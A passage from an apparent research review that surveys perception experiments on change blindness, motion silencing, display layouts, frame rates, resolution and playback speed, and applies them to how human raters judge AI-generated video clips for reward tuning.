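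In Rensink and colleagues' 2000 experiments, giving observers eight seconds to study the picture first did not help them find changes. Shortening the blank to 40 milliseconds helped, but observers were still slower than without one. Distractions can also make a change harder to notice while it remains in full view. When the researchers replaced the blank with six small chequered patches that flashed elsewhere in the picture, observers needed 3.2 alternations to find changes to prominent objects and 5.2 to find other changes, compared with 1.4 without any interruption.

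Viewers can also miss changes made across a film cut or while the camera is pointed elsewhere. In one film from *Failure to detect changes to attended objects in motion pictures* (Levin and Simons, 1997), an actor walks through an empty classroom and starts to sit down. The camera cuts to a closer view, and a different actor completes the action. Only a third of the 40 people who watched such films reported noticing the switch, although the actor was the only person on screen. *Current Approaches to Change Blindness* (Simons, 2000) describes another film in which the camera moved briefly away from a table. When the camera moved back, no one noticed that a box had replaced a soda bottle.

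### Changes too slow to attract attention

People can also miss a change without any interruption if it happens slowly enough. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, made 12-second films in which one object faded into or out of a photograph. Eleven people searched for the change and then clicked where they thought it had happened. Another 13 saw the original picture for 11.25 seconds, a blank for a quarter of a second, and then the altered picture. In a control experiment, nine people saw one picture replace the other instantly.

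| How the object appeared or vanished | Share of changes located |
|---|---|
| Instantly, with no blank | 97% |
| Across a quarter-second blank | 57.4% |
| In a 12-second fade | 64.3% |

The difference between the fade and the blank was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, where an object changed colour, people detected more changes across a blank than during a fade. This suggests that when a colour changes gradually, comparing an early picture with a late one can work better than watching the change happen.

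Frey and Whitney (2026), in *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, tested people who had no reason to expect a change. Each watched a cartoon couch slowly change colour for up to 40 seconds and then picked its current colour from a wheel. When asked afterward, only 43 of 198 people said the couch had changed. The colours they picked were closer to the couch's earlier colour than to its actual one, and the error grew as the change went on.

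Frey and Whitney attribute this to serial dependence, a tendency to see an object as looking more like it did a moment ago than it really does. In another version, the couch suddenly turned into a boat just before people reported the colour, and the error shrank. This suggests the bias is tied to the object, because a general preference for earlier colours should have affected the boat too. The bias also persisted when 12 people did many trials in a laboratory and knew the colour would change.

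Similar effects occur with faces. Frey and Whitney summarise an experiment in which viewers did not notice that a face was slowly changing expression, and reported the expression it had shown about three seconds earlier. In another experiment, viewers judged a face as too young if it had been ageing and too old if it had been growing younger. The experimenters did not ask those viewers whether they had noticed the change, so the result shows a bias in what they saw, not a detection rate.

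It is less clear whether a sudden event elsewhere makes a slow change even harder to see. Rensink and colleagues' experiment with flashing patches suggests that it would, but *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli* (2024) found no sign of this. Its videos combined a slow change with one to three quick ones, and people were no worse at reporting the slow change when there were more quick ones. With only 11 videos, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

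### Changes hidden by movement

Movement can hide changes that are neither slow nor interrupted. In *Motion Silences Awareness of Visual Change* (Suchow and Alvarez, 2011), objects changing in colour, brightness, size or shape appeared to stop changing when they moved. This happened even though observers attended to the objects, knew they were changing and could correctly judge their current state. Suchow and Alvarez call this effect silencing.

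A follow-up, *Background motion silences awareness of foreground change*, reports that silencing grows stronger as the objects move faster. The original explanation was that the visual system detects change separately at each place in the visual field, and a fast object leaves each place too soon for its changes to be detected. The follow-up rejects this explanation because background motion can silence changes in the foreground.

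Turi and Burr (2013), in *The "motion silencing" illusion results from global motion and crowding*, explain silencing differently. They showed observers three concentric rings of dots and asked in which of two presentations the dots in the middle ring were changing size. They concluded that silencing results from the shared movement of the whole group combined with crowding, in which close neighbours make an object hard to pick out. If so, silencing should affect a single person walking across an empty square much less than a face in a marching crowd.

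According to the science website cogsci.nl, the colour changes are considerably easier to see when viewers follow the moving dots with their eyes. When a clip has one main subject, viewers will probably follow it without being told to, but they can't follow every leaf on a tree or every person in a crowd.

### Predictions for identity drift and morphing

The following are predictions, since no one seems to have tested them on generated clips.

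Raters should often miss identity drift when they watch a clip straight through, and should notice it more often when they can compare an early frame with a late one. They could compare frames by pausing the clip and moving back and forth, or might see the difference when a looping clip restarts. But drift in a generated clip may be easier to see than the changes in these experiments, because the same total change would happen two to four times as fast in a clip of three to six seconds as in a 12-second fade.

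Raters may also underestimate the drift they do see. If a face drifts steadily over a five-second clip and raters perceive it as it was three seconds earlier, at the end they would see the face as it was at two seconds, with only 40% of the drift. The three-second figure is for changes of expression, and the lag may be shorter for faster changes or for features that define who a person is.

Morphing should be much easier to notice than drift if it happens quickly, in plain view and on something raters are already watching. A hand that grows a sixth finger in a tenth of a second produces the sort of motion signal that draws attention. The same defect should often go unnoticed if it coincides with a cut, a bright flash or a more obvious glitch elsewhere. It should also be harder to spot on a bystander than on the main character. If a man walks behind a pillar and comes out with a different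 face, raters may miss the change, as Levin and Simons's viewers did.

Silencing should make morphing harder to see in fast, crowded scenes. Slower playback should reveal more of it because objects move more slowly on the screen. This would be a reason to slow a clip down even at frame rates where slowing it makes flicker less visible.

If silencing is strong in ordinary footage, movement would hide some of the extra defects it brings, while defects in a nearly still clip would stay visible. This should weaken raters' tendency to prefer calm clips. If silencing occurs mostly in crowds of similar objects, it will make little difference in clips of the single people and animals that many prompts describe.

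Together, these predictions suggest that raters will vote against flicker and sudden morphing more than identity drift, even when they would find the drift just as objectionable if someone pointed it out. Reward tuning based on those votes would then penalise flicker and morphing more too.

### Warned raters and ordinary viewers

These findings may not all apply to raters, who know they are looking for faults, because many of the most striking failures to notice a change come from people who had no reason to expect one. Simons separates intentional experiments, in which observers search for a change, from incidental ones, in which they watch and answer questions afterward. The film and couch experiments were incidental, while the photographs with blanks and the 12-second fades were intentional.

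*Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999) describes an experiment in which viewers pressed a key each time a basketball team made a pass, and a woman with an umbrella walked through the game. Only six of the 28 viewers with this task reported seeing her, but everyone who watched without a task did. After two practice trials, 48% of those with the task noticed her. A rater who has already judged dozens of clips would probably also miss less than a newcomer.

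But people can still have trouble finding changes after being warned about them. Rensink and colleagues' observers knew what types of change to expect and still needed several seconds to find them, and people who searched the 12-second fades failed to locate about a third of the changes. Naming the right part of a photograph did help Rensink and colleagues' observers, so telling raters to check a particular place, such as the face or hands, may help more than telling them to look for defects in general.

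Checking a clip against its prompt could distract raters from defects. To check for "a red kite above three boats", a rater has to count boats and could miss a change in the sailor's face, much as counting passes distracted viewers from the umbrella. If so, raters should detect defects more often when they are asked about prompt matching and defects in separate viewings.

How alert raters should be depends on what the developer wants to know. Trained and warned raters are better at finding defects that a generator ought not to produce. But they may also penalise flaws that most of the audience would never see, and so possibly favour clips with less of the movement that the audience would have enjoyed. Raters who watch more casually better show what ordinary viewers will notice on a first viewing, but they will miss defects that become obvious on rewatching.

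## Experiments on side-by-side, sequential and in-place display

The layout of two clips on screen determines where raters look and how much they have to remember. Most experiments that compare layouts use still images. There seems to be only one direct comparison with video, and it had five participants.

### What each layout demands

A rater has five seconds to watch two five-second clips when they play side by side, and ten seconds when they play one after the other. When the clips play side by side, the rater can look directly at only one at a time. On a monitor 50 centimetres wide, viewed from 60 centimetres away, the centres of the two clips are about 23 degrees apart. In the model by Cai and colleagues, sensitivity to slow flicker has already fallen by more than half at 10 degrees from the centre of gaze.

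Suppose one clip has a brief defect, and raters notice it 80% of the time when they are looking at that clip and 20% of the time when they are looking at the other. If they are equally likely to be looking at either clip during the defect, they notice it 50% of the time when the clips play side by side and 80% of the time when the clips play one after the other. If raters who miss the defect guess, the clean clip wins 75% of the votes side by side and 90% sequentially.

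Much of this gap comes from the shorter viewing time. Playing the pair side by side twice takes ten seconds, the same as playing the clips once, one after the other. A rater who watches the left clip the first time and the right clip the second gets one chance to notice the defect while looking directly at it and one in peripheral vision. If those chances are independent, the detection rate is 84%.

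Side-by-side display also limits how wide each video can be. *GScomp-QA* (2026), a dataset paper on judging compressed three-dimensional scenes, shrank every video to 940 pixels wide so that two would fit on the screen. Shrinking a 1,920-pixel-wide clip to that width would remove about three quarters of its pixels.

Side-by-side comparison also requires memory. Men, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons*, liken it to a children's spot-the-difference puzzle, in which the viewer memorises a detail in one picture and then looks for it in the other. The viewer has to remember the detail for a fraction of a second when the clips are synchronised, but for at least five seconds when five-second clips play one after the other.

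The effect of layout probably depends on the defect. A rater can see a face melt without watching a second clip, so morphing and flicker should be easier to catch when the rater can give each clip full attention. Judging which of two dogs runs less, or which coat looks slightly sharper, requires a comparison, so side-by-side display may help. Neither layout helps raters much in detecting identity drift, because it happens within a single clip.

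### Four layouts with the same images

*Spotting the difference between pairs of nearly identical Perlin images* (Poom and Fällmar, 2022) tested four layouts on 30 people. The images were cloudy grey textures that resemble medical scans. Each pair was identical except for one faint blob, about two centimetres across, which nobody could pick out without comparing the two images. Participants had 30 seconds to find the blob and then marked its position. In the two in-place layouts, the images replaced each other every 400 milliseconds, either directly or after a 200-millisecond blank.

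| Layout | Blobs missed or marked in the wrong place | Searches that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 23% | 7% |
| One above the other | 43% | 6% |
| Same place, with a blank | 19% | 2.4% |
| Same place, no blank | 0.3% | 0% |

Without the blank, participants noticed the blob at once and failed only three times in 900 trials. They always did this condition last, so practice may have helped, but it is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Rensink and colleagues found the same contrast with photographs of everyday scenes.

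With the blank, in-place switching was barely more accurate than side-by-side display, and the difference in total misses was not statistically significant. Successful searches were faster with in-place switching, taking about six seconds instead of nine. People who missed many blobs in one layout also tended to miss many in the other, and the two sets of scores shared 77% of their variance. Poom and Fällmar suggest that people search in a similar way in both layouts. An eye movement between two pictures may hide a change much as a blank does.

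Twelve of the 30 participants did significantly worse with vertically stacked images than with side-by-side ones, and none did significantly better. Poom and Fällmar suggest that vertical eye movements are less accurate, or that people have less practice at comparing things vertically. The result matters for anyone who collects votes on phones, where two wide clips fit more easily one above the other, but nobody seems to have repeated the test with video. Stacking could also impair raters less when they choose the better clip, because they don't have to point to a difference.

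### Switching fast enough to produce flicker

Image-compression researchers use in-place switching in the flicker test. They alternate an original picture with its compressed copy several times a second, and the alternation makes any difference between them appear as flicker. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* describes one standard version, in which viewers see a steady original beside the alternating pair and have to say which one is not flickering.

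In an early experiment by Men and colleagues' research group, the flicker test was about twice as sensitive as side-by-side comparison. But the flicker tests took place in a laboratory and the side-by-side comparisons on a crowdsourcing platform, so the difference could have come from the participants or their screens. Men and colleagues call that result preliminary, and in their larger study they tested both methods on crowd workers.

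The researchers distorted ten photographs in seven ways, including blur, noise and compression, at 12 strengths spaced a quarter of a just noticeable difference (JND) apart. In the plain version, workers saw the original between two distorted copies and chose the copy that looked more like it. In the flicker version, they saw two distorted copies, each alternating with the original eight times a second, and chose the one that flickered more. The researchers also tried enlarging part of the picture to twice its size and doubling the numerical difference between each copy and the original. The pictures stayed up for five seconds, and workers had eight seconds to answer.

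The table shows the share of correct answers, with "not sure" counted as half a correct answer. The last column converts that share into a detection rate, assuming that workers who saw no difference guessed.

| Display | Correct answers | Implied detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 77.0% | 54% |
| Enlarged | 80.0% | 60% |
| Differences doubled | 80.0% | 60% |
| Enlarged, differences doubled | 77.9% | 56% |
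| Flicker | 84.7% | 69% |
| Flicker, differences doubled | 87.1% | 74% |
| Flicker, enlarged | 88.0% | 76% |
| All three | 86.3% | 73% |

Flicker alone helped more than enlarging the picture or doubling the differences, and workers did not take longer to answer. With all three changes, the average response time fell from 2.3 to 2.0 seconds.

Flicker helped most with weak distortions. Men and colleagues define sensitivity as how quickly the perceived distortion rises as the real distortion increases. Flicker more than doubled sensitivity for distortions up to about 1 JND, but less than doubled it near 2 JND. The old figure of "about twice as sensitive" is therefore roughly right for small differences but too high for large ones.

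The layout may not account for all of the gain, because the question changed too. Deciding which picture flickers more is simpler than deciding which looks more like a third picture, and viewers have two positions to watch instead of three. The flicker question also measures only how much a copy differs from the original. A patch that is sharper than the original flickers just as a blurred one does, even if people would prefer the sharper one.

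In a second experiment, which used only motion blur, Men and colleagues alternated two distorted copies with each other instead of always alternating a copy with the original. Combining flicker, enlargement and doubling raised sensitivity by a factor of 7.5, and 300 to 400 responses then gave as precise a scale as 10,000 responses to plain comparisons. A developer whose clips can alternate in place could therefore need far fewer responses.

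### Why some researchers slow the switching down

Testolina, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2024) compared fast and slow in-place switching in *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images*. Both groups of crowd workers judged two compressed versions of a photograph side by side, with each version alternating in place with the original. In the fast condition, the picture changed ten times a second, and the researchers also enlarged the pictures and doubled the differences between each version and the original. In the slow condition, workers held down a button to see the original and could switch at most twice a second.

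Perceived differences were about twice as large in the fast condition as in the slow one, and workers reached 75% correct at roughly half the distortion. Both conditions used in-place display, so the gain must come from the speed, the enlargement and the doubling, but the experiment cannot separate their effects.

Fast switching also changes how strong defects look relative to one another. When Men and colleagues combined it with enlargement, a range of 3 JND in the plain display stretched to 7 for jitter, a random displacement of pixels, but only to 5.5 for smeared colour, so two distortions that looked equally strong in the plain display no longer did. Testolina and colleagues corrected for this by using answers from the slow condition to fit a separate conversion for each combination of photograph and compression method. Without such a correction, a reward model for video generators trained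 on votes from a fast-switching display could learn to penalise some defects too heavily compared with others.

*In-place Double Stimulus Methodology for Subjective Assessment of High Quality Images* (2025) describes a method in which the rater switches between an original photograph and a compressed copy in the same position, then rates the damage from 0 to 100. The researchers limited switching to at most twice a second to prevent flicker, which exaggerates differences and could bias the ratings. Their scores correlated at 0.89 with the scale that Testolina and colleagues had obtained for the same photographs.

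The method is less precise than that correlation may suggest. Raters agreed least about medium levels of compression, and they scored some compressed copies as better than the originals. The researchers also discarded 116 of the 179 batches of answers, mostly because workers failed trick questions, such as a photograph paired with itself. They argue that in-place display makes differences easier to see than side-by-side display, but they didn't include a side-by-side group to test this.

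Careless workers can also distort side-by-side comparisons. When Testolina and colleagues showed identical pictures on the left and right, workers chose "right" more often than "left". The bias disappeared after they removed batches that failed a basic accuracy check. If a developer always put the tuned generator's clip on the right, this bias would make the tuning look more successful than it was, so the interface should choose the sides at random.

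### The direct test with video

Williams, Evdokimov and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of artifacts in clean and corrupted video pairs*, tested whether layout affects how well people find defects in video. Five participants compared a clean video with a corrupted copy and marked the places where they saw damage. The damage was compression, added noise or ghosting, which is a faint duplicate image, often trailing behind a moving object. The researchers used three interfaces:

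- both videos side by side
- one video at a time, with a control to toggle between them
- a split screen with a seam that participants could slide across the picture

Participants located about 25% of the corrupted pixels with every layout, but the type of damage made a significant difference, and ghosting was the hardest to find. Participants scanned more of the display in the side-by-side layout and moved the mouse more in the split-screen one. Only one participant's times differed significantly between layouts.

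This is weak evidence that layout makes no difference. Even if all five people had found more damage by toggling than by looking side by side, the result would not be statistically significant, because chance alone would make all five do better with the same layout one time in 16, and the usual threshold is one in 20. The size of the differences could provide stronger evidence, but only if they were large and consistent. For example, if each person tried two interfaces and the gap between their scores varied across people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an average gap of 12 points, such as 25% against 37%, would still not be significant.

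The experiment suggests that the kind of defect matters more than the layout when people search at their own pace. The result might be different with a time limit, because a rater who sees five seconds of video and then votes cannot make up for an awkward layout by looking longer.

The share of pixels also differs from the detection rate, because someone who notices a ghost but marks only its brightest edge scores poorly on pixels, yet would still vote against the clip. Williams and colleagues used aligned pairs throughout, since every corrupted video was a copy of the clean one, and they do not report testing the videos out of sync.

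### Playing clips in turn

In *Adaptive Paired-Comparison Method for Subjective Video Quality Assessment on Mobile Devices*, Storrs, Van Leuven and colleagues (2018) showed people ten-second clips on phones, one at a time and full screen. They compared three tasks, each with more than 20 raters. In the first, raters scored single clips from bad to excellent. In the second, they saw a high-quality original and then a compressed copy, and rated how annoying the difference was. In the third, they saw two versions of a clip and said whether the first or second was better. Software chose the quality of one version based on their earlier answers.

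Storrs and colleagues measured how far apart each task placed two quality levels, relative to the variation between raters. For the two lowest levels, this effect size was 4.5 when raters chose the better of two clips, 2.8 when they scored single clips and 1.3 when they rated annoyance. The team writes that both two-clip tasks separated the levels better than single ratings did, but their figures support this only for the choice task. The choice task was also the most repeatable. The same medium-quality clips appeared on two days, so the effect size between the days should have been zero. It was 0.06 for the choice task and 0.89 for single ratings.

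Both two-clip tasks played the clips one after the other, and no group saw them side by side. One task did better than single ratings and the other did worse, so sequential display cannot explain the difference. The wording of the question and the choice of comparison clips probably matter more. The results show that people can make fine comparisons from memory across ten-second clips, at least when both clips show the same scene.

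*HEMVIP* (Jonell, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) extended sequential viewing to as many as eight clips. The clips play one at a time in a single window, although the name stands for "human evaluation of multiple videos in parallel". Each clip has its own play button and rating slider on the same page, and clicking another button immediately replaces the current clip. A coloured border around the window matches the colour of the current clip's slider, so that raters can remember which clip they are scoring. The design resembles SAMVIQ, the method with free replay described earlier, but has no original video as a reference.

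Jonell and colleagues used ten-second clips of a virtual character gesturing while speaking. Software had generated most of the movement from the speech, so the clips are closer to AI-generated video than most of the material in this section. The clips on each page had the same voice and character but different gestures. An earlier study had compared the same clips in pairs, so the researchers could check whether their interface led to the same conclusions. They recruited 184 people in four groups, each of which answered a different question, such as how human-like the movements were.

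The two studies agreed on whether a difference was significant in 23 of 28 comparisons, and in the other five they agreed on which version was better. Using the size of the gaps between ratings as well as their direction raised agreement to 27 of 28. The interface therefore preserved the main rankings. But the raters judged whole performances, and the experiment did not measure whether they noticed brief defects.

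Raters spent an average of 176 seconds on each page of eight clips. In a related study, people took about 32 seconds to compare each pair. At that rate, comparing all 28 possible pairs of eight versions would take 896 seconds, about five times as long as rating them on one page. Raters spent about 22 seconds on each clip, enough to watch it twice, although they used some of that time to move sliders. Most participants found it repetitive to rate eight clips with the same sound, and Jonell and colleagues suggest that fewer might be better.

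### The case for and against synchronisation

No published experiment seems to have compared synchronised with unsynchronised playback of the same clips, or either with playing the clips in turn. The arguments for each method therefore rest on how the eyes and memory work.

There is a strong case for synchronising aligned pairs, such as two sharpened copies of the same video. If one copy runs half a second late, the leaves on a tree will be in different positions, and the rater has to work out which differences come from the delay. Synchronisation should also help raters judge timing, such as which of two glasses shatters first.

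Clips from different generators offer less to compare at any given moment. One glass may break after one second and the other after three, so a rater comparing the shards still has to remember the first break while waiting for the second. Each clip can also distract from the other. Rensink and colleagues found that patches flashing elsewhere in a picture made changes harder to notice. Sudden movement in the left clip might similarly make it harder to notice a hand deforming in the right one.

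Raters may also look more at a lively clip when it plays beside a nearly still one. They would then find more of its defects, which would favour the stiller clip, or they might enjoy the lively clip more and vote for it. An experimenter could test this by tracking raters' eyes while they compare a clip with a copy that has less movement.

Synchronised playback is also hard to maintain. A browser may start one clip late because the clip has not finished loading, and clips of different lengths go out of sync once they repeat. When a four-second clip and a five-second clip both loop, the shorter one is a second ahead by the time the longer one restarts. A developer who reports "synchronised playback" should therefore say whether the interface corrects late starts and what happens when the shorter clip ends.

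An interface can also keep both clips on screen and play them one after the other. The rater gets the full ten seconds of viewing, nothing moves in the other half of the screen, and it stays clear which clip is which. The drawbacks are a smaller picture and a longer wait between matching moments. Clips from different generators rarely have matching moments, so the wait should matter less for them. Playing both clips in sync at the end could help the rater compare the overall amount of movement.

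### Why in-place switching needs aligned pairs

The flicker test reveals differences between two pictures because everything else stays the same at each switch. When the clips come from different generators, the whole picture changes, so a deformed paw stands out no more than the grass around it.

Switching in place can make such defects easier to miss. If both clips keep running while only one is visible, the rater misses half of the material. In the earlier example, raters noticed a brief defect 80% of the time when looking at the right clip, so the detection rate would be 40% if each clip was visible half the time. That is lower than the 50% for side-by-side display, where the rater can still notice the defect in peripheral vision. Pausing the hidden clip would avoid this loss, but the rater would then watch two clips in turn with interruptions.

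Even aligned videos must be synchronized exactly when the display switches between them in place. Suppose a car crosses the screen at 300 pixels per second in a 30-frame-per-second video. If one copy is a frame late, the car jumps 10 pixels at every switch, which could easily hide a small difference in the car's shape. Few people would notice a one-frame delay if the videos played side by side.

A clip whose brightness changes several times a second will be hard to judge if the interface also switches between clips several times a second, because the rater cannot tell which flicker comes from the clip. Limiting the interface to two switches per second keeps each clip on screen for at least half a second, long enough for four full cycles of flicker at 8 Hz.

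Compressed or sharpened copies of one video form aligned pairs, and so do many edited videos and their originals. Developers can also guide a generator to make aligned pairs. Clips from a generator before and after reward tuning may be nearly aligned if they start from the same random noise and the tuning has changed little, but tuning that suppresses motion breaks the alignment. If a dog runs in the original clip and stands still in the tuned one, the two soon differ at every switch. The rater will see at once that the clips are different, but will have to watch each one play to decide which has the better movement.

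In-place switching might also help raters notice identity drift, if the interface alternates an early and a late frame of the same clip rather than two clips. The face would have to be in the same position and at the same angle in both frames, or software would have to crop and align it first. A slightly narrower jaw would then appear as a jump at one spot. Nobody seems to have tested this on generated video, and the method could make raters penalise drift they would never notice in normal playback.

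## Experiments on frame rate, resolution and playback speed

Every rating interface has to fit each clip to the screen's resolution and refresh rate, which can blur fine detail or make smooth movement uneven. Playing a clip faster or slower also changes what raters can see. Most experiments on these settings used camera footage.

### When the clip and the screen run at different rates

A screen can change its picture only when it redraws. In the simplest case, described by Rossi, Montanaro and de’Sperati (2018) in *Speed Biases With Real-Life Video Clips*, a screen redraws 60 times a second (60 Hz) and shows each frame of a 30-frames-per-second clip for exactly two redraws. At 24 frames per second, each frame would need two and a half redraws, so the player alternates between two and three.

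| Frame rate | Redraws per frame at 60 Hz | Time on screen at 60 Hz | Redraws per frame at 120 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 or 8 | 117 or 133 ms | 15 |
| 16 | 4, but 3 for every fourth frame | 67 or 50 ms | 7 or 8 |
| 24 | 2 or 3 | 33 or 50 ms | 5 |
| 25 | 2 or 3 | 33 or 50 ms | 5, but 4 for every fifth frame |
| 30 | 2 | 33 ms | 4 |
| 60 | 1 | 17 ms | 2 |

If a generated car moves 20 pixels per frame at 24 frames per second, a 60 Hz screen shows the frames alternately for 33 and 50 milliseconds, so the car's speed switches between 600 and 400 pixels per second. A rater could mistake this unevenness for a fault in the clip, although the screen causes it.

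Most video generators have frame rates that don't divide evenly into 60 Hz. *The Pulse of Motion* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the frame rates of 17 generators and variants. Thirteen run at 24 frames per second, two at 16 and one at 25. The only exception is Sora 2, which runs at 30.

It is less clear how often people notice uneven frame timing. Rossi and colleagues let viewers vary the frame rate of camera footage between 15 and 60 frames per second on a 60 Hz screen. Most settings made the timing uneven, but nobody reported irregular movement afterward. However, there were only 15 participants, and they were judging speed. Raters who compare an uneven clip with an even one might be more likely to notice the difference.

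Movement can also look jerky when frames are evenly spaced in time, because the object jumps too far between them. Display engineers call this judder. *BiPMAP* (2022), a software model of how people perceive motion on displays, predicts that judder increases as objects move faster and decreases as the camera records more frames per second. It also shows that judder can occur without visible flicker, so a rater may see jerky movement in a clip whose brightness looks steady.

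### Frame rate and perceived quality

Madhusudana, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of High Frame Rate Videos*, set the monitor's refresh rate to match each video's frame rate. They took 16 scenes filmed at 120 frames per second and dropped frames to make versions at 98, 82, 60, 30 and 24. They then compressed the originals and the new versions at five levels each, producing the 480 videos in the LIVE-YT-HFR dataset. Eighty-five students each watched half of the videos, one at a time, and rated them on a scale from bad to excellent.

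Ratings rose with frame rate, but the gains shrank above 60 frames per second. Even the step from 24 to 30 made a statistically significant difference in 15 of the 16 scenes. *Effect of High Frame Rates on 3D Video Quality of Experience* (Banitalebi-Dehkordi, 2018) found the same preference with 3D footage, where average ratings were 55% higher at 60 frames per second than at 24.

In LIVE-YT-HFR, the screen's refresh rate always matched the video's frame rate, so the gap between 24 and 30 frames per second comes from the frame rate itself. On an ordinary 60 Hz screen, the 24-frame version would also play unevenly, which could widen the gap. A pilot test provides some evidence against this. Madhusudana and colleagues had to drop frames at irregular intervals to make the 82- and 98-frame versions, and a few expert viewers still rated these higher than versions with lower frame rates. But that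 irregularity was only about 8 milliseconds, half as large as at 24 frames per second on a 60 Hz screen.

At low frame rates, scenes with a lot of camera movement scored lower than other scenes, and the difference shrank as the frame rate rose. If the same is true of generated video, showing every clip at a low frame rate will lower viewers' ratings of clips with more motion more than their ratings of clips with less. Reward tuning on those votes could then reduce motion in the generated videos. The evidence for this is indirect, since the moving and steady scenes had different subjects and the students rated overall quality.

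### Resolution, frame rate and compression together

In *A Subjective and Objective Study of Space-Time Subsampled Video Quality*, Lee, Paul and colleagues (2021) used 15 scenes that lasted 5.6 seconds on average, about as long as many generated clips. The originals had 3,840 × 2,160 pixels and ran at 60 or 120 frames per second. The researchers reduced some versions to as few as 960 × 540 pixels, dropped every second frame from some, and compressed each version to one of five bit rates (amounts of data per second). They restored all 437 versions to full size and frame rate before showing them, and 34 people rated each one after a single viewing.

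At high bit rates, videos with the full frame rate generally looked better than those with half, and the 540-pixel-high versions looked poor. At low bit rates, the order reversed. A smaller video has fewer pixels to encode with the same amount of data, so it needs less compression, and viewers minded the lost detail less than the compression damage. Fast movement could change this, as in a clip of American football where dropping frames made the video look worse even at low bit rates.

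If a rating website compresses every clip to the same bit rate, a 1,920 × 1,080 clip gets only 44% as much data per pixel as a 1,280 × 720 clip, because it has 2.25 times as many pixels. The generator with the higher-resolution output could then lose votes because of compression artifacts from the website.

The frame-rate result may not apply to clips that a generator makes at a low frame rate. Lee and colleagues filled in missing frames by blending the neighbouring ones, because repeating frames would have caused stutter and motion-estimation software sometimes fails badly. Blending can leave a faint double image around anything that moves, so their raters judged a different fault from the one they would see in a clip made at 24 frames per second.

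### How large a defect looks

To fit a 1,920-pixel-wide clip into half of a screen of the same width, a browser halves the clip's width and height. A defect 8 pixels wide, such as a deformed hand on a distant figure, then becomes 4 pixels wide.

When a browser shrinks a video, faint defects lose contrast as well as size. If one pixel flashes 8% brighter and the browser averages it with three steady neighbours, the flash drops to 2%. If neighbouring pixels flicker in opposite directions, averaging can cancel the flicker completely.

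How large the defect looks also depends on viewing distance. Vision scientists measure this as a visual angle, often in arcminutes, or sixtieths of a degree. For small objects,

angle in arcminutes ≈ 3,438 × width / distance

Madhusudana and colleagues used a screen 23.4 inches wide, placed 30 inches from the viewer. If a 1,920-pixel-wide clip fills that screen, an 8-pixel defect is about a tenth of an inch wide. The table shows the defect's visual angle from 30 inches and from 15 inches.

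| Viewing distance | Clip fills the screen | Clip fills half the width |
|---|---|---|
| 15 inches | 22 arcminutes | 11 arcminutes |
| 30 inches | 11 arcminutes | 5.6 arcminutes |

A person with normal eyesight can see high-contrast detail as small as about 1 arcminute, so this defect is large enough to see in all four cases, at least for someone looking straight at it. Finer defects may be too small to see in some of them. At 30 inches, for example, shimmer in a texture one pixel wide covers 1.4 arcminutes when the clip fills the screen and 0.7 when it fills half the width.

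A higher-resolution monitor can show two clips side by side without discarding pixels, but each clip still looks smaller than it would at full screen. Madhusudana and colleagues' screen was 3,840 pixels wide, so it could fit two 1,920-pixel-wide clips at full resolution, each taking up half the screen's width.

Viewing conditions vary widely when people rate videos at home. Sinno and Bovik (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Perceptual Video Quality*, collected ratings of phone and camera videos from 4,776 online workers. Most sat between 15 and 30 inches from the screen, so the same defect could look twice as large to one worker as to another. They used 83 screen resolutions, and only 31% had at least 1,920 × 1,080 pixels. If two 1,920-pixel-wide clips were shown side by side on a screen 1,280 pixels wide, each would shrink to 640 pixels wide and keep a ninth of its pixels. Higher-resolution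 screens are probably more common now.

In their online study, Sinno and Bovik set the browser's zoom to 100% so that it would not rescale the videos, excluded phones because they could not control the video size on them, and loaded each video fully before playing it. Even so, 23% of videos stalled at least briefly, which they attribute to workers' computers being too slow or busy. They recorded these stalls to account for them in the analysis.

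Shrinking a clip should hide fine flicker and drift in a small face much more than it hides suppressed motion, because viewers can easily see even in a small picture that a dog is standing still instead of running. Size also seems to have little effect on judgments of speed. Rossi and colleagues showed clips at the full size of a 21-inch monitor, at half that size and at a quarter, and found no overall effect on how fast the movement looked.

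An enlarged clip looks soft beside a sharp one because the software usually fills in new pixels by averaging existing ones, which adds no detail. A rater may vote against the soft clip even if the sharp one flickers more. But raters asked only about flicker may prefer the soft clip, because it has fewer fine textures that could flicker.

### Faster playback

Raters could judge more clips per hour if the clips played faster. In *CAPQ-FAST*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) tested faster playback on 75 videos, including news, films, dance and sport, which they sorted into five groups by how much the picture changed from frame to frame. Twenty-four people watched the videos on phones at speeds from normal to three times normal, and rated on a five-point scale how easily they could see and understand the content.

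| Videos | Points lost at double speed | Points lost at triple speed |
|---|---|---|
| Least movement | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Most movement | 2.49 | 3.33 |

At normal speed, the videos with the most movement and those with the least both scored close to 5. At double speed, scores fell 1.8 points more for the videos with the most movement. If generated clips respond the same way, speeding them up would give a large advantage to clips with suppressed motion.

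The size of this advantage is uncertain. Each group had only three videos per speed, so the choice of videos may have affected the scores. The videos with little movement also showed different scenes from the other videos, whereas a developer would want to know how people rate the same dog running and standing still. At triple speed, the player also skipped frames, which could remove a brief defect.

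Song and colleagues fitted a curve to the ratings, in which quality Q depends on playback speed S:

Q = αe^(−βS) + δ

For the group with the most movement, α is 9.67, β is 0.854 and δ is 0.839. The curve does not work for slow playback. At half speed, it predicts a score of about 7 on a scale that ends at 5.

### Slower playback

No published study seems to have measured how slowing down generated clips affects the detection rate for planted defects. The closest evidence comes from interviews in *Using an AI creativity system to explore how aesthetic experiences are processed* (2019), where people watched AI-made clips at different speeds. Some said that small details changed or disappeared too quickly at the faster speed. Others preferred the faster versions and found them more natural. One person who started with a fast version said the slow one then felt like a buffering video.

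At half speed, a clip made at 16 frames per second shows only eight frames a second, each for 125 milliseconds. The rater has more time to inspect a deformed hand, but the movement becomes choppy and harder to judge.

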